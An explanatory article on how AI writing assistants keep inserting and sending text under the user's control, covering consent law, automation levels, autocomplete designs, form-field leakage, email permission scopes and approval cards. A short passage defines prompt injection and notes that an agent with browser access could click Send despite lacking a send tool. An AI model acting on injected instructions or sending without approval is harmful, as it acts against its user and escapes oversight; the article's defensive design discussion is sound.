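# AI writing assistants that leave inserting and sending text to the user

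## What does it mean for a writing assistant never to act without consent?

A writing assistant is software that uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) to suggest words a person may use as their own. People use these assistants for emails, reports, application forms and social media posts. Some only suggest text and leave the user to insert or send it. Others can also put the text into a document, fill in a form or send a message.

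An assistant that never acts without consent can draft as much as the user wants, but its text goes into the user's document only with the user's approval, and goes to other people only if the user sends it or agrees to have it sent. A consent gate is a point where the software stops and waits for the user to allow the next step.

The idea is older than language models. Engineers working on remote-controlled undersea vehicles described a version of it in 1978, and two interface researchers publicly debated it in 1997. European privacy law has since carefully defined what counts as consent.

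### One email, four steps

A landlord emails a tenant, Maria, to ask whether a plumber can come on Thursday morning. Maria's email program includes a writing assistant, and her answer passes through four steps. First, the assistant generates a reply saying that Thursday is fine and that she will be home until noon. Second, it shows her the text, perhaps in a panel beside the message. The third step, insertion, puts the text into the reply box. The fourth, submission, makes the text take effect outside the user's own workspace. Submitting an email means sending it, while submitting other writing can mean posting, filing or signing it.

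Maria can undo everything herself until the reply is sent. After that, the landlord books the plumber, and if she turns out to be at work on Thursday, she has to write again and apologise. Inserting text matters less, but it can overwrite what she had already typed. If colleagues have the same document open, they also see the new text immediately.

| | Generates | Shows | Inserts | Submits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
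| Spell checker | Maria writes; the checker proposes single words | Checker | Checker, when Maria clicks a correction | Maria |
| Draft-only assistant | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant, when Maria clicks, or Maria by pasting | Maria |
| Approval-gated assistant | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant, after Maria approves |
| Autonomous agent | Agent | Possibly nobody | Agent | Agent |

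A draft-only assistant works like a spell checker, but with whole paragraphs. A spell checker underlines a word, offers a replacement and leaves the misspelling alone until the writer clicks. Autocorrect, however, changes the word as the writer types, without waiting for a click. An autonomous agent is a program that carries out a task through many actions by itself. If Maria told one in the morning to deal with her inbox, she might find out that it had emailed the plumber only when she looked in her sent folder.

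Draft-only and approval-gated assistants can look almost identical on screen, with some text and a button marked Send. With a draft-only assistant, the button belongs to the email program, and the assistant cannot press it. With an approval-gated assistant, the button is on an approval card, an on-screen request that shows the proposed action, and pressing it tells the assistant to send the email. Maria presses Send in both cases, but the approval-gated assistant could have sent the email without her, and only its settings prevented that.

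Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, a documentation page for agent developers, describes how such a gate works. The software pauses before a tool call, which is a language model's request to run a function, such as sending a message. If the call counts as allowed or trusted, it runs. Otherwise it goes to a person, who approves or cancels it. The gate therefore covers only what someone has configured it to cover. One changed setting can make an approval-gated assistant autonomous, whereas a draft-only assistant would need a new capability to act on its own.

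Ordinary consumer software has approval steps like this too. Todoist's *Add Human in the Loop to your automation* describes a to-do list automation that stops before a bulk deletion and displays the question "Delete 12 completed tasks?" with the options Delete and Cancel.

### What counts as explicit consent

For these assistants, consent to a step such as inserting or sending text is explicit when the user actively gives it beforehand, can see what will happen, and agrees to that step only.

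The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, sets a similar standard for how organisations handle personal data. It defines consent in detail, though it doesn't settle whether an assistant may send Maria's email. Recital 32, reproduced in Deceptive Design's *GDPR Recital 32*, requires a "clear affirmative act" that shows a free, specific, informed and unambiguous choice. Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count. Lawyers use "explicit" more narrowly. APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, describes explicit consent as an additional guarantee that the GDPR requires only in some situations.

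Silence is not consent because the user has done nothing. Imagine an assistant that shows Maria the plumber reply and sends it after thirty seconds unless she clicks Cancel. If she doesn't click, the software can't tell whether she read the reply and was content with it or had gone to make tea. Privacy law has a parallel case. According to JD Supra's *Chapter 8*, a guide to the GDPR's consent rules, a person who says nothing when given a chance to object has not validly consented. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the regulation, updated its guidelines in May 2020, and according to Lefevre, in *Cookie Walls And Scrolling Don't Make The Grade*, scrolling or swiping through a page can never count as the required affirmative action. By the same standard, scrolling to the end of a draft would not count as approving it.

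A pre-ticked box is trickier, because the user does click something. In Planet49, the EU's Court of Justice considered an online promotion whose entry form had a pre-ticked box agreeing to cookies, small files that websites store on a visitor's device. According to Mondaq's *Pre-checked boxes do not constitute valid consent under GDPR*, entrants then had to press a "participation button". They pressed it to enter the promotion, and the court held that the ticked box was not an affirmative action on their part. Clifford Chance's *Pre-ticked boxes are not valid forms of consent under the GDPR* (2020) also discusses Orange România, a telephone operator that relied on pre-ticked boxes in its subscription agreements to keep copies of customers' identity documents. The equivalent for Maria would be an approval card with the reply, a Send button and a pre-ticked box for "send follow-ups too". Pressing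 Send would show that she consented to the reply, but not to the follow-ups.

When a user asks an assistant to answer an email, she consents to it generating a reply, but not to it sending one. Suppose Maria types "answer the landlord and say Thursday works". She made the request beforehand and it concerns this specific email, but she hasn't seen the text. The assistant may add that she will be home until noon, or that the tap has dripped since March. Sending the reply would commit her to particular words before she has had a chance to read them.

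A check after the assistant has acted comes too late for consent, however thorough it is. *Human intervention and review*, a help page from the office automation company Magical, distinguishes "human-in-the-loop" operation, where a person approves each action beforehand, from "supervised autonomy", where the agent acts at once and a person reviews its logged decisions within a set period. The second suits cases where catching a mistake within 24 hours is fast enough. That may be true of reordering supplies, but most emails will have reached their reader by then. Withdrawing consent under privacy law has the same limit. APDCAT explains that people may withdraw consent at any time, but the withdrawal does not apply to what an organisation has already done.

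In a harder case, Maria dictates the whole sentence and adds "send that to the landlord". She knows the words, the recipient and the act, so a card asking whether she wants to send the message seems pedantic, and one can fairly argue that her instruction was consent. But the software may have misheard a word or picked the wrong address, and she could only discover that by seeing the finished message.

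Whether settings count as consent is disputed for a different reason. Under the British version of the recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 32 UK GDPR*, choosing technical settings can be a valid form of consent, and so can "conduct which clearly indicates" acceptance in its context. A user who switches on "always send meeting confirmations" deliberately gives a standing permission, which is consent given once for a class of future actions. This is real consent to the class, but the user has seen none of the messages, so it does not meet the stricter test for any one of them.

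### The ten levels of automation

The distinction between acting once a person approves and acting unless the person objects goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Robots could not yet do this work alone, so Sheridan and Verplank looked for ways to divide it between a person and a computer. They described ten levels, from the human doing everything to the computer doing everything. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a simplified list, which *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces.

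At level 4 the computer suggests one alternative and the person carries it out. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". At level 7 it acts and then informs the human. For sending email, a draft-only assistant is at level 4 and an approval-gated one is at level 5. If Maria walks away from her desk before approving or vetoing a reply, it stays unsent at level 5 but goes out at level 6 when the veto period ends. The 1978 table gave the person more time to intervene. In the excerpt that Johnson and colleagues adapt from it, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it".

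At level 6, the agent starts a countdown before the user has agreed to anything. This can feel harmless because countdowns are common in everyday software. *Time-Delayed Execution*, an entry in the anonymous online pattern library AI Design Patterns, recommends them for agents that send email, on the grounds that a cancellable delay interrupts people less than a confirmation box. It models the delay on Gmail's Undo Send, but Gmail's delay begins after the user has pressed Send, so it gives them a chance to withdraw consent they have already given.

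A single level of automation cannot describe a whole assistant. Johnson and colleagues point out that Sheridan and Verplank titled their table as one for "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers applied it to entire systems, and Sheridan remarked that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected". In their 2000 revision, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also split a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and executing the decision. A draft-only assistant may read the whole thread, work out what the landlord wants and pick the words without help, and still leave execution to Maria.

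Johnson and colleagues raise the more awkward objection that the levels may not form a ladder at all. Fetching options ranks below choosing among them. But if whoever fetches the options can filter them, and the person has no other way of knowing what they were, it is unclear who holds the power. If an assistant offers Maria three replies that all agree to Thursday, she still picks one, but the assistant has made most of the choice for her.

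Newer scales for AI agents descend from the 1978 one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this history and adopts five levels that Feng and colleagues proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission, and the approver may specify in advance when it must ask. An approval-gated writing assistant fits this description because it must ask before every submission. The user of a draft-only assistant is closer to a collaborator, who can freely change the agent's work and take it over at any point. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" among the unsolved problems of the approver's role.

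### Shneiderman against Maes

At two conferences, Shneiderman and Maes debated how much people should hand over to software (*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, 1997).

Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, argued for direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which a person points at visible objects, sees the effect within about a tenth of a second and can reverse it. His FilmFinder program showed 1,500 films as coloured dots, which users filtered with sliders. He valued this kind of control because he believed that people who can predict what a system will do are willing to take responsibility for the result. He thought talk of intelligent, autonomous agents weakened that willingness, and he could point to press articles that treated the computer as responsible.

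Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, argued for software agents, programs that learn a person's habits and act for them while they do something else. She said that the web was too large and disorderly to lay out on a screen, most new users had no training, and everyone had more to keep track of, so people would have to delegate at some point. She was content to lose control of the details. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would still leave the work to a mechanic.

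One of her examples relates closely to the dispute about standing permissions. In Kasbah, an online marketplace that her group had tested with 200 people, a seller could tell an agent to offer a second-hand U2 album at $12, go no lower than $9, and hold out on price until two months were nearly up. The seller consented in advance to a range of prices, and the agent then did the haggling.

When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes answered that she had deliberately worked on problems where mistakes do little harm, such as recommending the wrong web page, because agents that are always right would be very hard to build. A mistake in an email can do more harm than a bad recommendation but less than an error in a cockpit, and how much depends on the email.

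Maes and Shneiderman ended up agreeing more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation, insisted that users be able to bypass them, and said that users "must never feel out of control". Shneiderman said that one of her slides might have been his own. He also conceded "half a point": software could adapt out of sight, as a car engine does, provided that what the user sees stays predictable. They did not fully agree about responsibility. Maes agreed that people should be responsible for their agents but did not think the problem was unique to agents. Shneiderman described how a colleague had borrowed his autofocus camera to photograph the debate, and nearly every picture was spoiled because the camera focused on a poster in the background. He took part of the blame for not explaining the camera, gave the photographer some, and thought the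 manufacturer might deserve the rest.

Neither of them had an experiment that could settle the matter, and Shneiderman closed by pleading for studies of real users doing real tasks. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he called the ten levels "mind-limiting" because they run along one dimension, so that every gain in automation looks like a loss of human control. He proposed measuring the two separately and aiming for high levels of both. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates this scheme and its two ways of failing, which are over-automation (high automation with little human control) and over-control (the reverse). An assistant that writes Maria's whole reply but cannot send it is an attempt to combine high automation with high human control. It succeeds if she reads the reply before she presses the button, and if pressing it takes little effort.

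## How does text get from the assistant into the user's document?

Maria's reply to her landlord still has to get from the assistant into the reply box. Depending on the product, she might press one key, tap a button, approve changes one at a time, or copy and paste the text herself. These designs differ in how much work she has to do, how much text she accepts with each action, and how easily she can accept something by accident.

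### Grey text at the cursor

As Maria types "Thursday is f", the letters "ine for me" appear in grey after her cursor. They aren't part of her message until she presses Tab, which turns them into ordinary text that she can delete or undo like anything she typed herself. If she types something different, they disappear.

*Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google built Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence as the user types. With each keystroke, Gmail sends a request to a server, where a language model receives the user's text, the subject line, the previous email, the date and time, and the user's regional setting. The model extends the sentence a word at a time and keeps the most likely candidates at each step. It scores them by log probability, adjusted for length so that longer phrases aren't at a disadvantage. Gmail displays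 only the top candidate, and only if its score passes a threshold. At least 90% of requests must finish within 60 milliseconds, because a response feels instantaneous only up to about a tenth of a second.

Google sets the threshold according to how often it wants suggestions to appear, so a suggestion that passes may not be what the user wants to write. When the team tested one of its models on real emails, 85% of one-word suggestions matched the word the sender had written next, but only 32% of five-word suggestions matched the next five. A suggestion that doesn't match can still be a good one, since there are many ways to say the same thing, but someone who accepts the longer suggestions will often end up with different wording from what they would have typed unaided.

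A suggestion can also introduce an assumption about gender. After a sentence about meeting an investor, Smart Compose suggested "Did you want to meet him", but when the sentence was about a nurse, it suggested "her". Google then removed every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun. By 2019 Smart Compose was saving users more than a billion characters of typing a week, so even a rare fault could have affected many emails.

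The controls have changed little since then. Gmail shows suggestions by default. Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail* tells users on a computer to press Tab to accept one, and warns that suggestions may be factually incorrect. On Android, Google tells them to swipe across the grey text. In Google Docs, according to Google's *Use Smart Compose and Smart Reply*, users can also press the right-arrow key to accept a suggestion, or keep typing to reject it.

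Code editors offer finer control over how much to accept. GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, shows suggestions as dimmed "ghost text" that can run to several lines. GitHub's *Keyboard shortcuts* lists Tab for accepting a suggestion, Escape for dismissing it, and Ctrl or Command with the right arrow for taking only the next word. Microsoft (2025) added line-by-line acceptance to its Visual Studio editor, and GitHub (2026) has since let users there click inside a suggestion to accept everything up to that point. In another editor that Copilot supports, Tab takes only the first line. The programmer holds down Option to see the whole suggestion and presses Option and Tab together to accept it.

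The choice of key also affects how often writers accept a prediction by accident, because they press Space after every word but seldom press Tab in the middle of a sentence. On iPhones and Macs, Space accepts the grey prediction, as iDownloadBlog's *How to turn off inline text predictions* explains. iPhone Life's *Prevent Text Predictions from Putting Words in Your Mouth* advises people who keep accepting predictions by accident to switch them off.

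Apple's behaviour may vary between versions, though. In a post on Apple's support forum, *Not able to use space bar to utilize predictive text*, an iPhone owner running iOS 18.2 complained that pressing Space now dismissed the prediction, and that they had to slide a finger over the text to accept it. This would prevent most accidental insertions, but the owner found it awkward and wanted the old shortcut back.

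### Short replies to tap

An assistant can also offer Maria complete replies to choose from, instead of finishing her sentence. Google started work on Smart Reply after observing that about a quarter of email replies were no longer than 20 tokens (words or punctuation marks). *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that puts three short replies under an incoming email, each usable with one tap on a phone. The system soon assisted with 10% of mobile replies in Inbox, an email app that Google ran at the time.

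Smart Reply offered suggestions for only about 11% of messages. A separate model first estimated whether the user was likely to answer from a phone, and filtered out newsletters, open-ended questions and sensitive topics. The replies came from a fixed collection of common sentences, which software grouped by meaning and human raters checked. A model that wrote freely might have suggested "thanks hon!" as a reply to someone's manager, since people write that in real emails.

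The team's model strongly favoured positive answers, so Maria might have seen three ways to agree to Thursday and none to refuse. For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", it ranked variations on "Yes, I'll be there" highest. The team therefore stopped the system from showing two replies with the same meaning. If one of the top two was positive and none of the top three was negative, the system replaced the third with a negative reply. The final suggestions were "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow".

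Kannan and colleagues used rules for variety in the suggestions to give users "a real choice". When they switched the rules off, the click rate on suggestions fell by about 7.5%. The third position, where the more varied reply usually went, accounted for 20% of the suggestions people used.

Selecting a suggested reply sends it immediately in some current products but not in others. In Outlook, the user selects a reply and then selects Send, according to Microsoft's *Use suggested replies in Outlook*. On a phone, the user can edit the reply before sending it. In Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, selecting a suggested reply sends it immediately, and Microsoft turns the feature on by default. Suggested files in Teams go into a draft message instead, and the user must then tap Send, according to Microsoft's *Use file suggestions to quickly share content in Teams*.

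A tap in Teams can still be explicit consent, because the user sees the whole reply before tapping it. But the tap both inserts and sends the reply, so the user has no time to catch an accidental tap. Someone used to Outlook could easily tap a reply in Teams intending to edit it first, and send it to a colleague unedited.

### Changes to text that already exists

Suppose Maria has written the reply herself and wants the assistant to tidy it up. A suggestion card beside the text shows her wording and a proposed replacement, with buttons to accept or dismiss the change. Tracked changes show the edits in the document itself, with deleted words struck through and new words in colour until she accepts or rejects them.

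Both formats make it easy for Maria to accept only some changes, such as the corrected spelling but not the friendlier greeting. They also show exactly what would change, which is hard to see when an assistant returns a rewritten paragraph. However, she has to decide on each change. Thirty corrections take thirty clicks, unless she clicks "Accept all" and skips the individual decisions. Another drawback of tracked changes is that collaborators on a shared document can see the proposed words before Maria accepts them.

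Programmers now get proposed changes of this kind while they work. According to Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, Copilot uses a programmer's recent edits to suggest another change and where to make it. These suggestions can interrupt, so Visual Studio has a setting that collapses them into a small marker in the margin, which the programmer clicks when ready to look.

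### Previews and side panels

For longer drafts, many assistants show the whole text in a box outside the document, with buttons to insert it, replace existing text with it, or discard it. This lets the user read the draft before it changes the document. Insert adds the draft at the cursor, while Replace also removes the user's own words, so a careless click on Replace does more damage. To use only part of the draft, the user usually has to insert all of it and then delete the rest.

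SAP, a maker of business software, reverses this order in *AI Writing Assistant*, a design guideline for mobile apps. When a user taps a ready-made instruction such as "Make More Professional", the new text appears in the field immediately, highlighted in blue. The assistant rewrites everything in the field unless the user has already selected a passage. Undo and Redo move between versions. Done keeps the latest one, and Cancel discards the changes after a warning.

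In the web edition of SAP's guidelines, text streams into the field piece by piece, and pressing Stop restores what was there before. Afterwards, the user can step back through numbered versions. For applications that can't store versions, SAP recommends warning users that they may lose their text if they give another instruction.

When the new text appears in place, the user can judge its length and compare it with earlier versions without a separate insertion step. But she has only asked for a rewrite, and the new words are in the field before she has read them. On a phone, she at least approves the text by tapping Done. If she can only step back through versions, the new text stays unless she returns to an earlier one.

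With a side panel, the assistant writes in its own window, and Maria copies what she wants and pastes it into her email. The assistant needs no access to her document. She can take a single sentence as easily as the whole draft, and she is very unlikely to insert text by accident. But the extra work doesn't ensure that she reads what she pastes. A Copy button copies the whole answer at once, and people do paste it all in, sometimes including the chatbot's introductory line about having made the text more polite.

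| | How the user accepts | Accepting part | Undoing | Text taken on at once | Risk of accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey text | Tab, swipe or Space | By word or line in some editors | Delete or Undo | Usually a few words | High with Space, lower with Tab |
| Short replies | One tap | By editing, if the tap doesn't send | Delete before sending | A sentence | High, and costly if the tap sends |
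| Cards and tracked changes | One click per change | Yes | Undo | One change, or all with "Accept all" | Low for single changes |
| Preview | Insert or Replace | Usually by cutting afterwards | Undo | The whole draft | Low, but Replace can overwrite |
| Side panel | Copy, then paste | Any passage | Undo | Whatever the user copies | Very low |

Designs that take more effort to insert text do not always lead the writer to read more of it. Grey text takes the least effort to accept, but it is quick to read because it is only a few words at the cursor, where the writer is already looking. A preview also takes only one click, but that click may insert five paragraphs. If the aim is for Maria to know what she has accepted, single-key acceptance suits phrases much better than whole letters.

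### Tools that demand work first

A few designers make the user contribute something before the text can move on. *A Socratic AI Writing Tutor That Withholds Draft Text* (del Giglio, 2026) describes a tool for medical researchers learning to write up their studies. Ordinary chatbots produce a manuscript section on request, and its named author may never have thought it through.

The tutor divides the manuscript into eight parts and asks guiding questions about each. A second language model classifies every answer as substantive or not. The tutor produces a draft only after three substantive answers, and it offers the draft for the researcher to accept and edit, never inserting it automatically. The design therefore adds a check on the researcher's own reasoning before the usual consent to insertion.

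del Giglio demonstrated the tutor on a fictional study of liver cancer patients who received a combination of two drugs. In the sample sessions it declined requests to write the text outright, turned vague claims into exact figures, and corrected two technical errors. It built its drafts only from the trainee's own statements. However, a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, played both the trainee and the tutor. The sessions therefore show that the gate can work as intended with a cooperative trainee. They can't show whether real researchers learn more this way, or whether an impatient one would get another chatbot to write the three answers.

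Wikipedia has tried something similar with real users at a much larger scale. Its Content Translation tool gives volunteers a machine translation of an article from another language, which they are supposed to correct before publishing. The tool calculates how much of the machine translation they left unchanged. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, originally proposed blocking publication when more than 99% was unchanged, while letting each language's Wikipedia choose its own threshold.

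A later proposal from Wikimedia sets out a simpler system with two adjustable numbers, a limit (normally 95%) and a flexibility of 10 percentage points. The tool blocks publication if more than 95% of the text is unchanged machine output. If the share is between 85% and 95%, it publishes the article but warns the translator and tags the page for other editors to review. The limit drops to 85% for anyone who has had a translation deleted in the past 30 days.

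If the tool counted words, a volunteer who changed 40 words of a 1,000-word translation would leave 96% untouched and could not publish. Changing 60 words would be enough to publish with a warning, and changing 160 would remove the warning. If editors had deleted one of the volunteer's translations the week before, 60 changes would not be enough to publish.

The percentage measures editing, which is only a rough sign of checking. A volunteer could swap a few synonyms without looking at the original article, or read every line of an excellent translation and change almost nothing. Mathematical formulas also cause false alarms, because they should stay the same in any language. The proposal partly allows for good translations by letting volunteers mark a paragraph as reviewed, which takes five points off its score, so 90% unchanged text counts as 85%. But a volunteer can mark a paragraph as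 reviewed without reading it.

Experience with earlier versions suggests that the limits are easy to satisfy. On Wikimedia's task tracker, someone who had tested the tool reported that the publishing block disappeared after minimal changes and that users could simply mark warnings as resolved. The limits also annoyed one careful translator, who told Wikimedia that he preferred to publish the rough translation with only the obvious errors fixed, then do the real work in a different editor he found more comfortable. The reply was that communities didn't want poor translations, and that most agreed an entirely machine-made text was not an editor's "own work".

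Indonesian Wikipedia's editors asked for machine translation to be removed from the Content Translation tool altogether, according to Wikimedia's *Remove Machine Translation from Content Translation on Indonesian Wikipedia*. A related task proposed blocking articles there with more than 70% unchanged text. English Wikipedia's LLM-assisted translation guideline requires a person skilled in both languages to review AI-translated text before it goes into an article.

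English Wikipedia's editors have also penalised bad results directly. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* reports on translators working for OKA, an organisation that advertised $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week. Under a new rule, editors will block an OKA translator who receives four warnings within six months for content that fails verification and then adds more such content. Unlike an edit count, this gives translators a reason to check facts, but the penalty comes only after errors have reached readers.

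*Variables Affecting Deletion Rate of Articles* puts the deletion rate of articles made with Content Translation at about 3%, against about 12% for other new articles. Wikimedia's language team uses such figures to adjust the limits. The gap can't be credited to the limits alone, because a translated article already exists on another Wikipedia, where the community has usually accepted that its subject deserves an article.

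### Why filling a form field needs its own consent

Text that Maria inserts into a private document and then deletes has probably not reached anyone else, but text entered in a web form might have. Suppose she applies for another flat online. The form asks why she is moving, and her assistant fills in a paragraph about the dripping tap and her quarrel with the landlord. Even if she clears the field and closes the page without pressing Submit, the website, or a company whose code runs on it, may already have the paragraph.

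Most websites run scripts, small programs that make pages interactive, and many of these come from outside advertising or analytics companies. A script can run code at every key press and send the key to a server. *Exposed* (2025) defines this as keylogging when the script captures every keystroke before submission, including those in password fields. Keylogging is an invasive form of session recording, in which a script records a visitor's mouse movements, scrolling and typing. A script can also wait and then read a field's contents directly.

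Senol, Acar and colleagues (2022), in *Leaky Forms*, measured how often the 100,000 most popular websites sent out a visitor's email address before the visitor submitted the form. In May and June 2021 their software visited the sites from Germany and the United States and filled in email and password fields without submitting anything. It then searched the outgoing traffic for the email address, including scrambled versions, because companies often convert an address into a hash, a fixed string of characters that lets them recognise the same person elsewhere.

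Email addresses reached tracking companies from 1,844 websites in the European visit (3.0% of those where the software could fill in a field) and 2,950 in the American one (4.8%). Some scripts sent the address letter by letter as the software typed. The team counted only traffic to trackers, excluding ordinary uses such as a website checking whether a username is still free. Among the large categories, fashion and beauty sites had the highest leak rate, at 19% of those that the software filled in from the United States.

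Senol and colleagues found that trackers accidentally collected passwords on 52 websites. In 50 cases, the cause was the session recording in Yandex Metrica, an analytics service. Yandex had written filters to exclude passwords, but they failed on certain sites, almost all built with the same programming framework. Two tracking companies released fixes after the researchers reported the problem.

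Refusing cookies offered little protection. Among the sites where the software recognised a consent banner, 202 leaked during the European visit when the software ignored the banner, and 201 leaked when it rejected everything. The American figures were 228 and 199.

A later study, *Every Keystroke You Make* (Munir, Demir and colleagues, 2025), covered any text in a form and any outside company. The researchers ran tests from California on 15,000 websites. On 38.5% of them, outside scripts had set themselves up to detect key presses, and on at least 3.2% the scripts sent what they caught to an outside server. Far more sites, 14.5%, let outside companies collect unsubmitted form contents by other means, most often by reading the page directly. The two studies counted different things, so the higher figure isn't evidence that leaks have become more common. Some of the collection has an obvious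 purpose, such as when a site uses Google's search box and Google needs the typed letters to suggest searches.

The 14.5% is probably the more relevant figure for writing assistants. An assistant can place a paragraph in a field without simulating any key presses, so a script that reads the field would capture the text even if one that only records keys missed it. The assistant can also increase the loss. Maria might have typed one cautious sentence, but a full draft could include her address, her income and details from old emails.

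Users can receive unsolicited email as a result. Munir and colleagues entered a different email address on each website and never submitted a form, yet the addresses entered on 50 sites received unsolicited emails. They detected keystroke interception on only three of those sites and could not establish how the other addresses had leaked.

Browser makers and password-manager companies have long dealt with a version of this problem. Senol and colleagues cite earlier research that found outside scripts placing invisible login forms on web pages. Browsers automatically filled in the forms with saved details, and the scripts collected the email addresses. One defence is to require a user gesture, such as a click or a key press, before a page can obtain saved information. Chrome, for example, may display a saved password as soon as a login page loads, but it hides the password from the page's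 scripts until the user interacts with the page. Many password managers go further and fill in nothing until the user picks a login.

The stricter rule is the better model for a writing assistant. A click anywhere on a page shows only that someone is there, since Maria may have been closing an advert. If she chooses "Insert" beneath a draft that is labelled with the website and field, she shows that she wants this text to go to this page. That choice is meaningful only if the assistant has first shown her the draft in its own window. SAP's approach of writing into the field and asking afterwards would be unsuitable on an unfamiliar website, because Undo clears the field on Maria's screen but can't retrieve a copy from someone else's server.

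## How is the power to send kept with the user?

Once Maria's reply is in the reply box, the only step left is to send it. Developers have three ways to stop the assistant from doing that on its own. The strongest is to give the assistant no means of sending. A weaker way is to let it send, but have software outside the language model block each email until the user approves it. The weakest is to train or instruct the model to ask first, and rely on it to do so.

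### An assistant with no means of sending

A language model can save a draft or send an email only by calling a tool, and developers decide which tools it can call. If they provide "search messages" and "create draft" but not "send message", any call to send an email fails, even if the model has misunderstood the user or is following a prompt injection. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the assistant reads and meant to make it act against its user's wishes.

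An attacker who can't make the assistant send an email might still get it to draft one with the wrong bank details, and the user might then send it.

Leaving out a send function also does little good if the assistant can operate a browser where Maria is logged in to her email. It can open the reply and click Send, and her email provider will normally treat the click as hers. Providers could recognise some agents by a signature. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025 to carry out tasks on websites, cryptographically signs every web request it makes, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. An email provider could use the signature to refuse the agent's clicks on Send, but it would have to choose to do so, and other agents may not sign their requests.

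Text can also reach people through calendar invitations, which carry a message to everyone invited, and web forms, which deliver one to the website's owner. An assistant that can run its own code may be able to contact other computers directly. OpenAI restricted this ability in ChatGPT agent. Code that the agent ran in its terminal could initially use the network only to download images and certain datasets, according to the company's safety report, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

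Developers who promise that an assistant can't send anything have to check whether anything else it can do would let it send text. They may need to keep it out of logged-in browsers or block the websites where it could post. Companies that use GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, can restrict it to approved websites and desktop applications.

### What Gmail and Outlook let a connected program do

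When Maria connects an outside assistant to her email account, the provider shows her the permission scopes the assistant requests, and she agrees or refuses. Each scope is a set of actions that the provider lets the program perform. The provider enforces the scopes on its own servers, so a program that attempts anything else gets an error. In Outlook, but not in Gmail, this lets Maria rely on a draft-only promise without trusting the company that made the assistant.

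Google's list of Gmail scopes includes one for drafts, gmail.compose, with the description "Manage drafts and send emails." No scope on the list covers drafts alone. According to Google's instructions, gmail.compose is sufficient permission to send a saved draft. An assistant that uses this scope to save a reply in Maria's Drafts folder can therefore also send it.

Google's separate scope for sending, gmail.send, doesn't help here. It suits a program such as a shop's order system, which sends emails without needing to manage anyone's drafts. It can't send an existing draft, according to OpenWork Labs' *Send an existing Gmail draft*. For add-ons, small programs that run inside Gmail, Google has a version of the drafting scope that applies only while the user is interacting with the add-on, but this version also allows sending.

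Microsoft requires separate permissions for drafting and sending email. An Outlook assistant needs the Mail.ReadWrite permission to create a draft, which Microsoft says "does not include permission to send mail." Only the Mail.Send permission lets a program send an existing draft. If an assistant has only Mail.ReadWrite, Microsoft's servers will refuse its attempt to send the user's reply.

| | Gmail | Outlook |
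|---|---|---|
| Permission for saving drafts | gmail.compose | Mail.ReadWrite |
| Does it also allow sending? | Yes | No |
| What stops a draft-only assistant from sending by this route | The assistant maker's own software | Microsoft's servers |
| What the user can check | Little, since the permission includes sending | That the program has not requested Mail.Send |

A company can still make a draft-only assistant for Gmail by giving the model a function for creating drafts but none for sending them, and keeping the credentials for Maria's account where the model can't reach them. But Maria then depends on the company's software and its future decisions. A programming error, a new feature or a thief with the stored credentials could send email in her name, and Google would allow it because the assistant's permission covers sending. A safer design requests permission only to read her email,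 which doesn't allow sending, and shows the reply in a side panel for her to copy.

Outlook's separation has limits too, because Mail.ReadWrite lets a program change and delete emails as well as create them. An assistant could therefore alter a finished reply in Maria's Drafts folder. If she sent it without rereading it, she would send words she had never seen, perhaps to a different address. Microsoft (2026) announced restrictions on programs that change an email's subject, text or recipients, but they don't apply to drafts.

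At work, the person who grants permission may not be the person whose name is on the email. Microsoft offers a form of Mail.Send that lets a program send as any user in an organisation, with nobody signed in. It needs an administrator's approval, but not each employee's.

### Software that blocks each send

An approval-gated assistant holds the model's call to the send function until the user approves it, even if the model never mentions that it is about to send something.

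Work, a workplace agent from the French AI company Mistral AI, stops for the user's approval before any action that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something in a connected service. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* lists sending an email and creating a calendar event as examples. The user can choose Continue, Decline or Always allow, which gives standing permission. Mistral AI tells users to check the recipients, subject and content before they continue. Work also has a stop button for actions already under way, but users should treat an action as done once it has reached the other service.

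Some confirmation requirements have many exceptions. Glean, which makes workplace search and AI agents, pauses its agents for confirmation before they write to other systems. But according to Glean's *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write actions*, the pause applies only to interactive sessions in its web app. The person who builds an agent can exempt particular steps, and scheduled agents can perform a small set of write actions without showing a confirmation card.

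Glean's card shows the application, the record if known, and a short description of the planned action. For some actions, pressing Allow opens a preview that the user can edit. Google and Microsoft actions that create emails have no preview, so Allow runs them directly. Glean suggests editing the result afterwards, which works for a draft but not for a sent email. It also advises builders to have the agent display its text in an earlier step. If Maria's agent did this, she could read the reply before the card appeared, but she would still need some assurance that the agent would send that same reply.

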